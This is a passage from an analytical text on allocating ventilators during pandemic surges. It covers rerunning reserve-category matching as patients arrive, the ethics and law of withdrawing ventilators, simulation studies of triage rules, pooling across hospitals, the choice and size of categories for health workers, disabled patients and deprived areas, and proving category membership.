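Sequential matching and the alternatives to it all choose among patients who are waiting at the same time, but hospitals rarely see such a group. In a surge, patients arrive one after another for weeks, and each needs a ventilator immediately, when most ventilators are already in use. At the New York hospital system that Walsh and colleagues studied, the median patient from the worst two weeks of spring 2020 spent 12 days on a ventilator, and a quarter spent 25 days or more. Patients improve or get worse over that time, which changes their claims to a ventilator.

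Pathak and colleagues accept that their one-shot model doesn't fit patients who arrive while ventilators are in use. The model suits vaccines, because each dose can be used only once and people can wait until there are enough doses to divide. A ventilator can be used again after its user recovers or dies, and patients who need one can't wait. Pathak and colleagues therefore suggest thinking of the hospital as allocating each ventilator afresh at every instant, not once per patient.

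### Running the allocation again

Whenever a new patient arrives, the triage officer updates the scores, puts the patients who are on ventilators back into the pool with the newcomer, and fills the categories again in the usual order. Patients on ventilators who win a unit again keep the machine they have, even if it now counts against another category.

Suppose a hospital has one unreserved ventilator, which it allocates first, and one reserved for health workers. It ranks patients by SOFA score, lowest first. Health worker A, with a score of 5, is on the unreserved ventilator, and health worker D, with a score of 9, is on the reserved one. Then B, who is not a health worker, arrives with a score of 4.

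| Situation | Unreserved unit | Health workers' unit | No ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before B arrives | A | D | Nobody |
| Rerun, with withdrawal allowed | B | A | D |
| No withdrawal allowed | A | D | B |

Rerunning the match gives B the unreserved unit and moves A, on paper only, to the health workers' unit. D loses the ventilator, even though B was never a candidate for D's category, because only one ventilator is reserved for health workers and A now has it.

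A change in a patient's condition can have similar effects. If A had worsened to a score of 10 the day before, A and D would have swapped categories and both kept their ventilators, but A would then have lost the ventilator instead of D when B arrived.

Every rerun meets the three requirements of eligibility, non-wastefulness and respect of priorities, and the hospital can publish new cutoffs each time. But those requirements apply to one allocation at a time, so they don't limit how often a ventilator is moved from one patient to another. This matters most for lotteries. If a hospital drew new lottery numbers every day, and a patient had a 90 per cent chance of keeping the ventilator in each draw, the chance of keeping it through twelve draws would be 28 per cent. Many patients would spend days on a ventilator, then lose it and die. A hospital with a lottery category should at least give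 each patient one number for the whole stay.

Ranking by SOFA score can also favor newcomers over patients already on ventilators. Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*, studied 807 COVID-19 patients in the Bronx, whose average score was 3.7 when they went on a ventilator and 6.3 two days later. A newcomer will therefore often outrank someone who had the same score two days earlier, but the difference in their current scores may be a poor guide to who is more likely to live. A rerun needs a ranking that estimates each patient's chances from now on, using what doctors have learned since treatment began.

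Most protocols that allow withdrawal avoid constantly rerunning the allocation by giving each patient a time trial. According to *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), protocols from Pittsburgh and Saskatchewan reassess patients every three days, slightly less often than New York's. In the paper's simulation of these protocols, patients already on ventilators come ahead of everyone else until their next reassessment. The University of California's protocol gives them less protection, since it reallocates ventilators daily and updates priorities only every third day.

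During a time trial, the effect is the same as a ban on withdrawal. If A and D had started three-day trials the day before B arrived, B would not get a ventilator and would be very unlikely to survive until the trials ended.

### The dispute over withdrawal

Opponents of withdrawal think a hospital owes D something it doesn't yet owe B, because its doctors have begun treating D, and D will die because they stop for someone else's benefit. But Grand-Clément and colleagues report that ethicists generally consider removing a ventilator at reassessment morally equivalent to refusing one at the start, though removing it may distress staff more.

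A ban on withdrawal also comes close to first come, first served. In *Beyond Individual Triage*, Pugh, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) agree with New York's planners that this penalises people who cannot easily reach a hospital. They also appeal to temporal neutrality, the principle that when a harm occurs makes no difference to how much it matters. B's death is no less bad because B fell ill a day after D. They mention the option of offering patients with moderate chances a trial of fixed length, followed by withdrawal if they get worse or don't improve much. Patients then know the terms from the start, which partly answers the objection that withdrawal breaks a commitment, but not the objection that it causes a death.

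As of June 2020, most American guidelines supported withdrawing a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. Pathak and colleagues cite a review that found 25 states whose protocols discussed the ethics of such reassignment, but they describe the issue as still widely disputed in the United States.

Germany took the opposite position in December 2022, when its parliament passed a law on triage during shortages caused at least partly by infectious disease. The law allowed doctors to consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival and barred them from taking treatment from one patient to give it to another. As the Library of Congress reports in *Germany* (2025), the Federal Constitutional Court declared the law void in a decision published in November 2025. The court held that the law infringed doctors' freedom to practise their profession and that the federal parliament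 had no power to pass it. Two of the eight judges dissented.

The court did not decide whether a ban on withdrawal would be lawful if the right legislature passed one, a point the German disability council (Deutscher Behindertenrat) has stressed. The 16 federal states could now adopt their own bans. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), federal and state disability commissioners called on the states to agree quickly on uniform rules against discrimination. In *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025), Bremen's medical chamber welcomed the ruling. It had opposed the ban since 2022 because it feared that doctors would have too little room to act.

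*Für eine Neuregelung der pandemiebedingten Triage* (2024), an article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, made the stronger criticism that the ban rendered all the other triage rules practically irrelevant. This is only a slight exaggeration. If a hospital has eight ventilators and patients use them for 12 days on average, one comes free about every 36 hours. Priorities then matter only among the few patients who need a ventilator at that moment.

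### Simulations of triage over time

The case for withdrawal depends on whether hospitals can tell who will benefit. Grand-Clément and colleagues tried to improve on New York's rule with machine learning. They used the records of 807 patients who were put on ventilators at three Montefiore hospitals between March and May 2020. Of these patients, 543 died. The hospitals never ran out of ventilators, so the records show what happened to each patient with treatment.

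The researchers modelled a patient's illness as a series of states, defined by the SOFA score and whether it was rising or falling. They used the records to estimate the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. In the model, the hospital either provides the ventilator or excludes the patient at the start, after 48 hours and after 120 hours. The model assigned a penalty of 100 to a death and 1 to a survival, and raised the penalty by 10 per cent for each further period on the ventilator. This increase stood in for the shortage, because a model of all the patients competing at once would have been too large to solve.

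An algorithm then worked backwards from the last decision to find the choices with the lowest expected cost. At each step it allowed only rules that fit on a small decision tree, so that doctors could read and debate them. The version based on SOFA scores alone excludes patients who score 11 or more at the start or 10 or more at a reassessment.

To test the rules, the researchers drew 100 sets of arrivals from the same records and simulated the surge in two-hour steps. These are the average numbers of deaths with 180 ventilators, about 70 per cent of the hospitals' actual peak use, if 99 per cent of excluded patients die:

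| Rule | Deaths | Deaths above 543 |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 585.3 | 42.3 |
| New York's guideline | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| Decision tree, SOFA only | 574.1 | 31.1 |
| Best policy without the tree restriction | 568.5 | 25.5 |

New York's guideline takes ventilators away from patients, which first come, first served does not, but it saved only two or three more lives. Grand-Clément and colleagues conclude that removing a patient from a ventilator may not be ethically justified without a clear gain in lives saved. The decision tree cut the extra deaths by 22 per cent compared with New York's rule, mainly because it excluded fewer people. Adding other illnesses and demographic data made little difference. Adding age alone made the results worse, because that tree excluded about 234 patients on average instead of 192.

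After patients had been treated for at least 48 hours, all the rules were better than at the start at identifying those who would die even with a ventilator. More than 40 per cent of the patients whom New York's rule turned away at the start would have survived on a ventilator, compared with 33 per cent of all the patients. Doctors therefore know more about a patient's chances once treatment is under way, when acting on that knowledge means taking the patient off the ventilator.

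The study covers one hospital system early in the pandemic, and the researchers tested their rules on the same patients they had used to design them. This may make the results look better than they would on new patients, though a rule with only two thresholds is unlikely to overfit much.

The 2023 simulation by Walsh and colleagues found a similar problem with New York's rule. Of 674 patients, about 164 were denied a ventilator or had one withdrawn, with withdrawals making up 94 per cent of these cases. About 44 per cent of the 164 would have survived with a ventilator, compared with 35 per cent of the new patients who received the withdrawn machines, a difference just short of statistical significance. Nearly half of the 164 had been on a ventilator for a week or more and had middling scores, or low scores that weren't improving. In reality, 61 per cent of this group went home. When the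 researchers split the lowest tier by current score, the share of potential survivors among patients denied or taken off ventilators fell to 25 per cent, although the number of such patients rose by about 24. So the harm came largely from how the guideline chose patients for withdrawal, and a better rule could reduce it.

Later work has used more powerful methods. Li, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources*, trained a neural network that accounts for each patient's progress and how patients affect one another. In their experiments, it reduced excess deaths and distributed ventilators more equally than existing protocols, but such a network is harder to explain to a family than two thresholds. *Optimal Targeting in Dynamic Systems* (2025) aims for simple rules again, combining machine-learning estimates of treatment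 effects with capacity limits that change over time.

In 2026 Walsh and colleagues described a larger simulation, with 2,365 patients and eight ways of allocating ventilators, but left the outcomes for a later paper. None of the eight methods is a reserve system. Walsh and colleagues criticised most earlier simulations for testing only the first decision, often by drawing a small group of patients and treating them as if they had all arrived together.

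Professional guidance has not settled the matter either. In *Guidelines for the Allocation of Critical Care Resources to Adults* (March 2026), Nates, Sicoutris and Jayaprakash reported that a panel of the American Society of Critical Care Medicine found too little evidence to recommend for or against a formal triage tool, or to choose between clinical judgement and order of arrival. According to *SCCM Guidelines for Allocation of Critical Care Resources*, a trade-press summary, some modelling suggests that dynamic allocation slightly improves outcomes, but the panel found no direct comparisons.

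### Reserves when patients keep their ventilators

Where a hospital is not allowed to take ventilators away from patients, Pathak and colleagues propose ranking current users at the top of every reserve category for as long as they are entitled to the machine. The officer can then run the usual procedure, and only free ventilators will go to new patients.

The order of the categories still matters. Suppose D recovers just after B arrives, and E, a health worker with a score of 11, needs a ventilator on the same day. A is still using a ventilator and so ranks first in both categories. If the hospital fills the unreserved unit first, A's ventilator counts as that unit and E gets the free ventilator as a health worker. If it fills the health workers' unit first, A's ventilator counts as that unit and B gets the free one.

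Under this arrangement, a soft reserve may not help its group. Early in a surge, few health workers may be ill, so the reserved ventilators go to other patients. A nurse who falls ill a week later finds them all occupied, and her priority doesn't help her until one is free. If the hospital could withdraw ventilators, it could have treated the other patients in the meantime and moved a ventilator to her when she arrived.

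The hospital could instead keep a ventilator empty for a health worker who may arrive later. In the one-shot model, a unit left idle under a hard reserve helps nobody. When patients arrive over time, the idle unit might save a later health worker, but the hospital would have to let a waiting patient die while a working ventilator sat unused. Pugh and colleagues point out that temporal neutrality doesn't require treating a forecast as certain. The strength of the reason to prevent a death depends on how probable that death is, and the waiting patient's death is nearly certain.

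Holding a ventilator back could still sometimes save more lives, because patients need ventilators for different lengths of time. Suppose the waiting patient has a 50 per cent chance of survival and would need 20 days. If the hospital waits two days and then treats two patients in succession, each with a 40 per cent chance of survival and needing nine days, it can expect to save 0.8 lives instead of 0.5. This argument favours patients who need less time on a ventilator, whatever their job, so it doesn't support a reserve specifically for health workers. It also requires a reliable forecast of who will arrive.

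*Fair Healthcare Rationing to Maximize Dynamic Utilities* (2023) models the allocation of vaccines or hospital beds that become available day by day, for people in different categories who may be unavailable on some days. If the whole schedule is known in advance, its algorithm finds the allocation with the greatest total benefit. If it must decide each day without knowing the future, it guarantees only an approximation of that maximum benefit. Both versions respect eligibility and give people no reason to hide a category they belong to. But the model expresses priorities as amounts of benefit, so a committee would again have to put different values on one scale, which reserves were meant to avoid.

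### Reserves smaller than one ventilator

Percentage reserves are hard to apply in small hospitals because they may not come to a whole number of ventilators. Ten per cent of eight ventilators, for example, is 0.8. Rounding down leaves the group with no reserve, while rounding up gives it one ventilator, or 12.5 per cent of the supply. With two or three such groups, rounding up could reserve a large part of the supply.

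Even a whole unit may often have no patients from its group. If one in ten ventilator patients belongs to the group and patients arrive independently, eight patients chosen without regard to the group will include none of its members 43 per cent of the time.

A hospital could instead apply the percentage to ventilators as they come free, giving the group first claim on every tenth one. With eight machines and an average stay of 12 days, about 20 come free in a month, so the group would have first claim on two. If no member is waiting when the tenth machine comes free, the hospital can give it to someone else and carry the claim over to the next one. The committee would have to accept that a group with longer stays will then occupy more than 10 per cent of the machines at any one time.

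### Pooling across hospitals

Ten hospitals with eight ventilators each could jointly reserve exactly eight for health workers. Since categories exist only for accounting, the hospitals could pool the reserve without moving anything. When a ventilator comes free at one hospital and health workers hold fewer than eight across the region, a health worker waiting there would have first claim on it. The hospitals would need shared, up-to-date records, and a health worker could still be waiting at a hospital where no ventilator comes free.

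They would also need a common protocol. Sohmer, Fridman and colleagues (2025), in *Winning the Lottery*, applied six American protocols to the same nine invented patients, with three ventilators free. Under the protocols from Pittsburgh and a Florida hospital system, the same three patients received ventilators. The Maryland, New York and California protocols each produced a different set of three, and Nebraska's had no way to break a tie. A nurse with a SOFA score of 14 received a ventilator only under California's, which exempted certain workers from scoring for a time. The test covers a single moment and very few patients, but it shows that whether a patient gets a ventilator can depend on which hospital they reach.

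Full pooling requires moving patients or machines. In *Ethical heuristics for pandemic allocation of ventilators across hospitals*, Palacios-González, Pugh and colleagues (2021) warn against assuming that hospitals can transfer patients safely, even in large cities. Mexico City had too few ambulances to do so, and one patient there went to seven hospitals before being admitted. The American panel made no recommendation on transfers because the evidence was very weak.

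New ventilators are easier to direct. Pugh and colleagues imagine a country with four regions and 1,000 extra ventilators, and compare dividing the machines by population with dividing them by expected shortage per head. They prefer using expected shortage, as the more plausible way to give people equal access. The last two columns below give the chance that a patient who needs a ventilator at the peak would get one.

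| Region | Existing ventilators | Peak need | Chance if divided by population | Chance if divided by shortage per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 1,000 | 2,000 | 64% | 58% |
| Deprived urban area | 700 | 2,500 | 41% | 38% |
| Rural area | 300 | 2,200 | 21% | 36% |
| Affluent younger city | 500 | 1,000 | 72% | 60% |

Dividing the machines by shortage per head helps the rural area, but leaves its patients far behind those in the affluent city. To make the chances as equal as possible, the government would have to send about 640 machines to the rural area, 360 to the deprived urban area and none to the other two. Patients in both poorer regions would then have a 43 per cent chance, while those in the capital and the affluent city would still have a 50 per cent chance.

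Dividing ventilators equally may not save the most lives, because a ventilator does more good where there are enough nurses. Palacios-González and colleagues compare two full six-bed intensive-care units, one with two nurses per shift and the other with three, and would send a new ventilator to the unit with three. Survival rates are a less reliable guide than staffing, as Pugh and colleagues note, because a region can raise its rate by turning away the sickest patients.

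A government can also keep some machines in a central store until it sees where the surge is worst. *A Dynamic Inventory Rationing Model for Last-Mile Delivery of Medication* (2026) studies a similar choice in Liberia, where health facilities can hold scarce medicines back or send them out to community health workers. In its model, adjusting the split between the two as stocks change gives a much better balance between cost and fairness across areas. Ventilators are harder to manage this way because a machine sent to a hospital may be in use for weeks, and moving it sooner means taking it from a patient.

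## Which groups get a category, and how many ventilators

Before sequential matching or any of its alternatives can be used, a committee has to decide which groups get a category and how many ventilators each category contains. The committee's reason for favouring a group also affects who belongs to the group, how many ventilators it should get, and whether its category should come before or after the unreserved ventilators.

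### Health workers and other essential staff

Whether instrumental value can justify a category for health workers depends on how long the emergency lasts. Many survivors of severe lung failure are still out of work a year later. If a surge lasts two months, a nurse who needs a ventilator at its peak will probably not return before it ends. White and colleagues had a short influenza pandemic in mind when they doubted that the argument applied to ventilators. COVID-19 came back in waves for more than two years, so some nurses who fell ill in April 2020 could have returned by the following winter. No committee knew in April that the pandemic would last that long.

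Pathak and colleagues define instrumental value more broadly, to include people who will help others if promised treatment. A nurse may be more willing to come to work if she knows she has a claim to a ventilator. That benefit comes before she falls ill, so it doesn't depend on her recovery. But she has to believe the promise, and a reserve filled first might not improve her chances at all. The argument is plausible, but they don't measure how many workers such a promise would keep at work.

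Reciprocity doesn't require recovery either, because it concerns the risk the nurse has already taken. One objection is that a community can reciprocate with better pay, protective equipment and life insurance, without taking a ventilator from somebody else. But money doesn't help her if she dies of the illness she risked catching, so the objection is a better reason to keep the reserve small than to have none.

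The two arguments also favour different workers. Reciprocity favours those with the most exposure, including cleaners on COVID wards and aides in nursing homes, while instrumental value favours those who are hardest to replace, such as intensive-care nurses. The clause that Massachusetts later dropped covered everyone whose work directly supports the care of others, which would include the cleaners. A committee that relies on both arguments has to decide whether to include a consultant who works from home and whether to include a bus driver.

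Doctors seem to favour some priority for health workers. Ghamari, Abbasi-Kangevari and colleagues (2022), in *Priorities Towards Fair Allocation of Ventilators During COVID-19 Pandemic*, surveyed 35 medical specialists, 14 of them in Iran. About 66 per cent gave frontline health workers high priority for ventilators, and 57 per cent gave it to other health workers. The panel was small, and nearly two-thirds had never had to make such a choice. Respondents could answer only "high", "equal" or "low", so the survey doesn't show whether they would have preferred the priority to cover only some of the ventilators.

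### Disabled patients

Disabled people and their advocates have made several complaints about survival-based triage, and only some of these complaints warrant a reserve. Explicit exclusions are the simplest to fix because a state can delete them, as Alabama did. The law professor Samuel Bagenstos, who argues that such exclusions are illegal, gives the example of Tennessee, whose protocol excluded people with spinal muscular atrophy who need help with daily activities.

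Scoring can also count a disability as acute illness. DREDF (2020), the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund, warned that a person with a speech disability might get a higher SOFA score because she cannot give a verbal response. SOFA grades brain function using a coma scale on which speech counts for up to five of fifteen points. An alert patient who never speaks could lose four of these, which would add 2 to her SOFA score. Under New York's guideline, a patient whose score should be 6 would then score 8 and drop from the red tier to the yellow. Comparing each patient with her usual condition would correct this error.

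Even an accurate score leaves a harder problem, because some disabilities do lower a patient's chance of survival or lengthen her stay on a ventilator. Hellman and Nicholson (2021), in *Rationing and Disability*, argue that removing exclusions and scoring patients more individually would only "tinker at the margins", because the aim of saving the most lives itself predictably disadvantages disabled people and racial minorities.

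They examine four grounds for choosing between patients. According to a summary of their 2020 draft by the University of Virginia School of Law, where Hellman teaches, they think ranking patients by expected quality of life or life expectancy would probably violate the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). They find probability of survival and recovery time harder to judge. They consider recovery time the closest to permissible, but would still require adjustments. Under New York's time trials, for instance, a disabled patient might need longer to reach each benchmark.

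Their broader solution is a reserve for disabled patients. They say, in a passage that Pathak and colleagues quote, that this reserve should be protective and filled before the unreserved units, because the ADA emphasises "equal rather than superior opportunity". They accept that health workers might deserve a boost, which could be given by filling their reserve last.

A numerical example shows why the order fits their purpose. Suppose there are 100 ventilators and 200 patients, 40 of them disabled. With equal chances, disabled patients would get 20 ventilators. On a day when their scores are poor, only 10 rank in the top 100. A minimum guarantee of 20 raises their total to 20, and so does an over-and-above reserve of 11, which adds to the 9 who rank in the top 89. On another day, their scores are as good as everyone else's, and 20 would get ventilators without any reserve. The minimum guarantee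 then has no effect, but the over-and-above reserve raises their total to about 29, more than an equal share.

Wasserman (2021) agrees in *How to Compromise on Saving the Most Lives* that a reserve is both a principled and a practical compromise. Govind Persad, a law professor who has worked with Pathak on reserves, defends the use of medical evidence to save more lives. In *Disability Law and the Case for Evidence-Based Triage in a Pandemic* (Persad 2020), he objects that critics treat disabled people as if they were all alike, overlook less visible victims, and use the social causes of scarcity to justify saving fewer lives.

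The first of these objections also applies to a disability reserve. If the officer ranks its members by expected survival, the ventilators go to those with the best prospects. A deaf man with healthy lungs, whom SOFA may not disadvantage, would come ahead of a woman with advanced muscular disease. The reserve could meet its target without reaching the people it was meant to help. A committee could limit membership to patients whose disability worsens their score, or hold a lottery within the category, but either change would reduce expected survival further.

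The disability category could also be very large. The ADA covers any physical or mental impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, and since 2008 those activities have included the working of major organs. Many patients with serious heart disease, diabetes or cancer would therefore qualify. If half of all ventilator patients count as disabled, a guaranteed minimum of 20 per cent will rarely have any effect.

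Ari Ne'eman, a disability advocate, has argued that ignoring medical differences between patients can be worth some loss of life. A small lottery category is closer to his view than a disability reserve ranked by chance of survival. It also spares the hospital from deciding who is disabled.

People who already use a ventilator at home fear that a hospital will reassign it to another patient, and no reserve addresses that fear. In October 2020, disability organisations sued New York because its guideline allowed hospitals to do this when such a patient came in for acute care. The direct remedy is to exclude personal ventilators from the supply that hospitals allocate.

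### Residents of deprived areas

People who have had little access to medical care are more likely to have untreated chronic disease, which makes COVID-19 more dangerous for them and also lowers their priority under a point system. Pathak and colleagues cite critics of the Massachusetts guidance who expected it to widen existing inequalities for this reason. SOFA scores may also be inaccurate for some racial groups. A reserve for residents of deprived areas would offset part of this disadvantage without anyone having to ask each patient about their income or life history.

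Two indices are in common use. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin maintain the Area Deprivation Index, which combines 17 census measures of income, education, employment and housing. It ranks block groups, which usually have 600 to 3,000 residents, from 1 to 100 nationally, with 100 the most deprived. The published version doesn't put its measures on a common scale before combining them, so home values count heavily, and poor neighbourhoods in expensive cities can look better off than they are.

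The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed the Social Vulnerability Index for disaster planning. It ranks larger areas, called census tracts, on 16 measures and combines the ranks into a percentile. Besides poverty, the measures include age, disability, crowded housing, lack of a car and limited English. One is the share of residents who belong to racial or ethnic minorities, which the Area Deprivation Index leaves out.

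Any area measure misses poor people who live outside the chosen areas. Suppose a committee creates a category for the most deprived areas, which hold a quarter of a population of 10,000. In those areas, 40 per cent of residents are poor, compared with 15 per cent elsewhere. The category covers 1,000 poor people and misses 1,125. It also covers 1,500 people who aren't poor. Smaller areas usually reduce these errors but don't remove them. People without a fixed address may not fit into any area, and a nursing home's postcode is weak evidence of how its residents lived before they moved there.

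Defenders of area measures can reply that these measures should be compared with the other information a hospital could get. A hospital has an address for most patients but no reliable way to check their income in the hour before they need a ventilator. This is a good answer to the charge of inaccuracy, but it doesn't help a poor patient from a prosperous district who loses a ventilator to a well-paid resident of a deprived one.

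The ranking within the category can also undermine its purpose. If the officer ranks residents by a point table, those with the least chronic disease come first, even though chronic disease was much of the reason for the category. A committee could rank patients by SOFA alone for the reserved ventilators and count other illnesses only for the unreserved ones.

### Donors, parents and patients without COVID-19

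Some proposals use a category to encourage people to help others. Pathak and colleagues suggest a small "good Samaritan" category for people who have joined vaccine trials, given a kidney to a stranger or donated a lot of blood. It could also include patients who join a kidney exchange even though they already have a compatible donor. By one estimate they cite, 180 more Americans could get a transplant for every 10 per cent of compatible patient-donor pairs who joined. Israel, Singapore, Chile and China have used a similar incentive, giving registered organ donors priority for transplants.

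One objection is that a category for donors would favour the healthy, since many people are too ill or disabled to donate. Pathak and colleagues expect the category to be more controversial among ethicists than with the public. The case for it rests almost entirely on encouraging people to donate, and a tiny chance of needing a rationed ventilator is probably a weak incentive.

In the survey by Ghamari and colleagues, about 89 per cent of the panel gave high priority to pregnant women and 77 per cent to mothers of children under five. The questionnaire didn't ask about fathers or people who care for elderly relatives. A category for carers could include them and would be justified by the needs of dependants, but a committee would have to explain why a childless patient should have a smaller chance of living.

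People also disagreed about whether hospitals should consider if COVID-19 patients had chosen to be vaccinated. Some wanted this, while others thought it would punish patients for their choices. Pathak and colleagues mention a reserve for patients who don't have COVID-19 as a way to protect access to care without asking anyone's vaccination status. It would keep some ventilators available for patients such as those injured in car crashes during a surge of infections, whatever had caused the surge.

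### Legal limits in the United States

The ADA applies to state governments and most private hospitals. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 applies to organisations that receive federal funds, which include nearly all hospitals. Both laws remain in force and require reasonable changes to policies that would otherwise disadvantage disabled people. In March 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued triage guidance that many news outlets reported as a ban on considering disability. Persad explained in *How Triage During COVID-19 Can be Fair to Patients with Disabilities* (2020) that the guidance still allowed individual assessments based on evidence.

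HHS published a new Section 504 rule on 9 May 2024, and it took effect that July (HHS, *Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 Final Rule*). Nassau Suffolk Law Services, a legal aid organisation, explains that doctors may not base treatment decisions on stereotypes about disabled people, on the judgement that they will burden others, or on the belief that their lives have less value. In May 2026 HHS postponed some of the rule's deadlines, which concern websites, mobile applications and certain electronic systems, according to AAPD's *Leading Disability Organizations* (2026), a protest by disability groups. HHS did not postpone the rules on treatment decisions.

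Lawyers still disagree about whether hospitals may consider how long a patient will need a ventilator. DREDF says that hospitals may not consider the extra resources a disability requires, including longer treatment. In *Disability Law and the Case for Evidence-Based Triage in a Pandemic*, Persad argues that they may consider a patient's chance of survival and how much of a scarce treatment she will probably use, and that they may give health workers priority. He notes that HHS closed a complaint against Pennsylvania as satisfactorily resolved, which gives his reading some support but doesn't establish that every part of a protocol is lawful. The New York case about personal ventilators had not settled the question either when Disability Rights New York (DRNY) reported in 2021 that it had appealed the dismissal.

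Since 2008, the ADA has expressly barred claims by people who say they were treated unfairly for not having a disability. Hellman and Nicholson's argument therefore shows which kind of reserve best fits the Act's purpose, but not that a hospital would break the Act by filling a disability reserve last, which boosts disabled patients' chances.

Age is a legally riskier basis for a category. The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 bars discrimination against people of any age in federally funded programmes. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act also prohibits age discrimination in covered health programmes, as noted in *HHS OCR issues guidance on updated disability provisions*, a notice from Indiana's medical association (ISMA). The 1975 Act has exceptions, including one for using age where a programme's normal operation requires it, so a hospital might defend using age as evidence about survival.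 A category that favours 30-year-olds because they have lived less of their lives would be harder to defend.

Courts would almost certainly strike down a category defined by race. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection requires a state to show that any racial classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In 2023 the Supreme Court found that race-conscious university admissions did not meet this test. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 imposes similar limits on private hospitals that take federal funds.

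Deprivation indices are legally much safer because they classify places, and courts have generally accepted neutral criteria unless officials chose them to sort people by race. But in July 2025 the US Attorney General warned recipients of federal funds against using geography as a proxy for race. A state that adopts the Social Vulnerability Index with its minority measure risks being accused of this. It could drop the measure or use the Area Deprivation Index, and should record its reasons for choosing the areas.

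### Setting the size of a reserve

A committee can set the size of a group's reserve by the group's share of the population, by its share of the patients who need ventilators, or by negotiation. Population share is easy to look up and explain, but it doesn't give patients equal chances if the group is sicker than average.

Suppose 200 patients in a region each need one of 100 ventilators. One area has 20 per cent of the region's population but 70 of the patients, and a single list would give them only 15 ventilators. A minimum guarantee of 20, based on the area's share of population, raises their chance of treatment from 21 to 29 per cent, while patients from elsewhere still have a 62 per cent chance. A guarantee of 35, based on the area's share of need, gives everyone a 50 per cent chance. Share of need therefore suits a reserve meant to provide equal opportunity, but it is harder to use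 because it changes from week to week and hospital records omit people who never reached a hospital.

A committee can't work out from either share how large a reward health workers deserve, so it has to negotiate. India settled its reserves for government jobs after more than a decade of public argument, and they cover about half of all posts. A pandemic allows far less time. For vaccines, Persad and two colleagues suggested, only as an illustration, giving half the first doses to frontline health workers, a quarter to people living or working in high-risk settings, and the rest to others. Pathak and colleagues quote this proposal.

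Whatever method a committee uses, the effect of the percentage it chooses depends heavily on the number of patients, their condition and the order of the categories. The table shows the effect of reserving 20 of 100 ventilators when 200 patients need one.

| Members of the group among the 200 patients | Their scores | Treated without a reserve | Minimum guarantee of 20 | Over-and-above reserve of 20 |
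|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Same as others | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | Same as others | 20 | 20 | 36 |
| 40 | Worse; 10 in the top 100 and 8 in the top 80 | 10 | 20 | 28 |

In the top row, every member of the group gets a ventilator, however ill, while fewer than half of the other patients do. In the second row, the minimum guarantee has no effect. A hospital that publishes "20 per cent for health workers" could therefore be promising to treat all of them or giving them no advantage.

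Vaccine planners faced the same issue. The expert committee that advised the US government in 2020 proposed reserving 10 per cent of doses for the most vulnerable quarter of each state. The committee meant these doses to be added to what those areas would otherwise get. As a minimum guarantee, 10 per cent would rarely have mattered, because it was far below the group's share of the population. Connecticut later chose a minimum guarantee of 25 per cent so that vulnerable communities would not fall below their share.

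A committee can test a proposed category size on records of past patients, or on invented patients if it has no records, and publish how many people from each group would get ventilators. It should also decide in advance when it will review the size, so that no officer can change the size after seeing who is waiting.

### Proving membership at the bedside

Most of the theory assumes that the hospital knows which categories each patient qualifies for. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Certifying Priority in Evidence-Based Allocation*, ask what people must be able to prove before an institution can apply its priorities. In their model, people cannot forge documents but may hold some back. A group is *certifiable* if the institution can choose documents to accept so that every member has at least one of them and no outsider has any. Let D be the group and M⁻¹(m) the set of people who could produce document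 m. The group is certifiable exactly when

D = ⋃ {M⁻¹(m) : M⁻¹(m) ⊆ D},

which means that the documents available only to members together cover all the members.

Suppose a hospital reserves ventilators for staff who treat COVID-19 patients. Its own ward nurses can prove they qualify because they appear on a rota. Agency nurses on the same wards have only a letter from their agency, which gives an identical letter to temporary office staff. Accepting the letter would let office staff into the category, while refusing it would exclude agency nurses who qualify. The group isn't certifiable until the agency's letters show which staff treat COVID-19 patients.

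Huang and Lee's cautious fix is to limit the category to the largest part of the group that can prove membership, here the ward nurses. This stops false claims but excludes the agency nurses, who have taken the same risks, because their paperwork is poor. A hospital that cares about reciprocity might prefer to include them, even if that also lets in a few office workers.

A single list needs different evidence. For each cutoff, a patient who belongs above it must have a document that nobody below it could produce, though someone with higher priority could have the same document. This requirement can be hard to meet when the list rewards the absence of something. In the point table from White and colleagues, patients with no other illness get the best grade for life-years. A medical record can prove heart disease, but a patient without records cannot easily prove that she has no serious illness.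 If the hospital believes patients without records, those with hidden illnesses gain priority, but if it assumes the worst, as Huang and Lee's repair would, people who have rarely seen a doctor lose priority.

Reserves don't avoid this difficulty if the officer uses the same point table to rank patients within each category. Huang and Lee's theorem covers only who is eligible for a reserve, and the choice among eligible people comes in a later step. To rank a nurse within a health workers' category by the point table, the officer would need evidence of both her job and her medical history.

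Even with perfect evidence, a single list could not reproduce every set of reserves. Huang and Lee prove that one list can have a cutoff that separates each group from everyone else only if the groups are nested, meaning that one of any two groups contains the other. This is because everyone above a higher cutoff is also above every lower one. Health workers and residents of deprived areas are not nested, because some nurses live in prosperous areas and some residents of deprived areas aren't health workers.

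Their own example is about housing. Applicants get 2 points each for disability, homelessness and a clean tenancy record, and 1 each for being a veteran and for family status. A disabled applicant, a homeless applicant and a veteran with a family, all with clean records, each have 4 points and a two-thirds chance of getting one of two homes. If one home is reserved for disabled people and the other for homeless people, the veteran gets nothing. Better documents would not remove this difference, because points for any of these claims count toward the same total, whereas each reserved home is set aside for a particular group.

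The model fits some parts of hospital triage poorly. A patient who is struggling to breathe cannot choose which documents to submit, and her family may not be there. The hospital can collect much of the evidence itself, in advance. Employers can supply lists of staff with their duties, patient records usually contain an address, and doctors can record a disability when they examine the patient. Patients who arrive unconscious and without identification will still miss categories they qualify for. Under a soft reserve, the unit then goes to somebody else, whereas in Huang and Lee's model it stays unused if nobody can prove a claim to it.

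Accepting a patient's word and checking later would help people without documents, but the committee would need to decide beforehand what to do when a claim turns out to be false. If the officer finds after two days that a man on a reserved ventilator never worked in a hospital, the hospital must either take him off it or let him keep a ventilator he got through a false claim.

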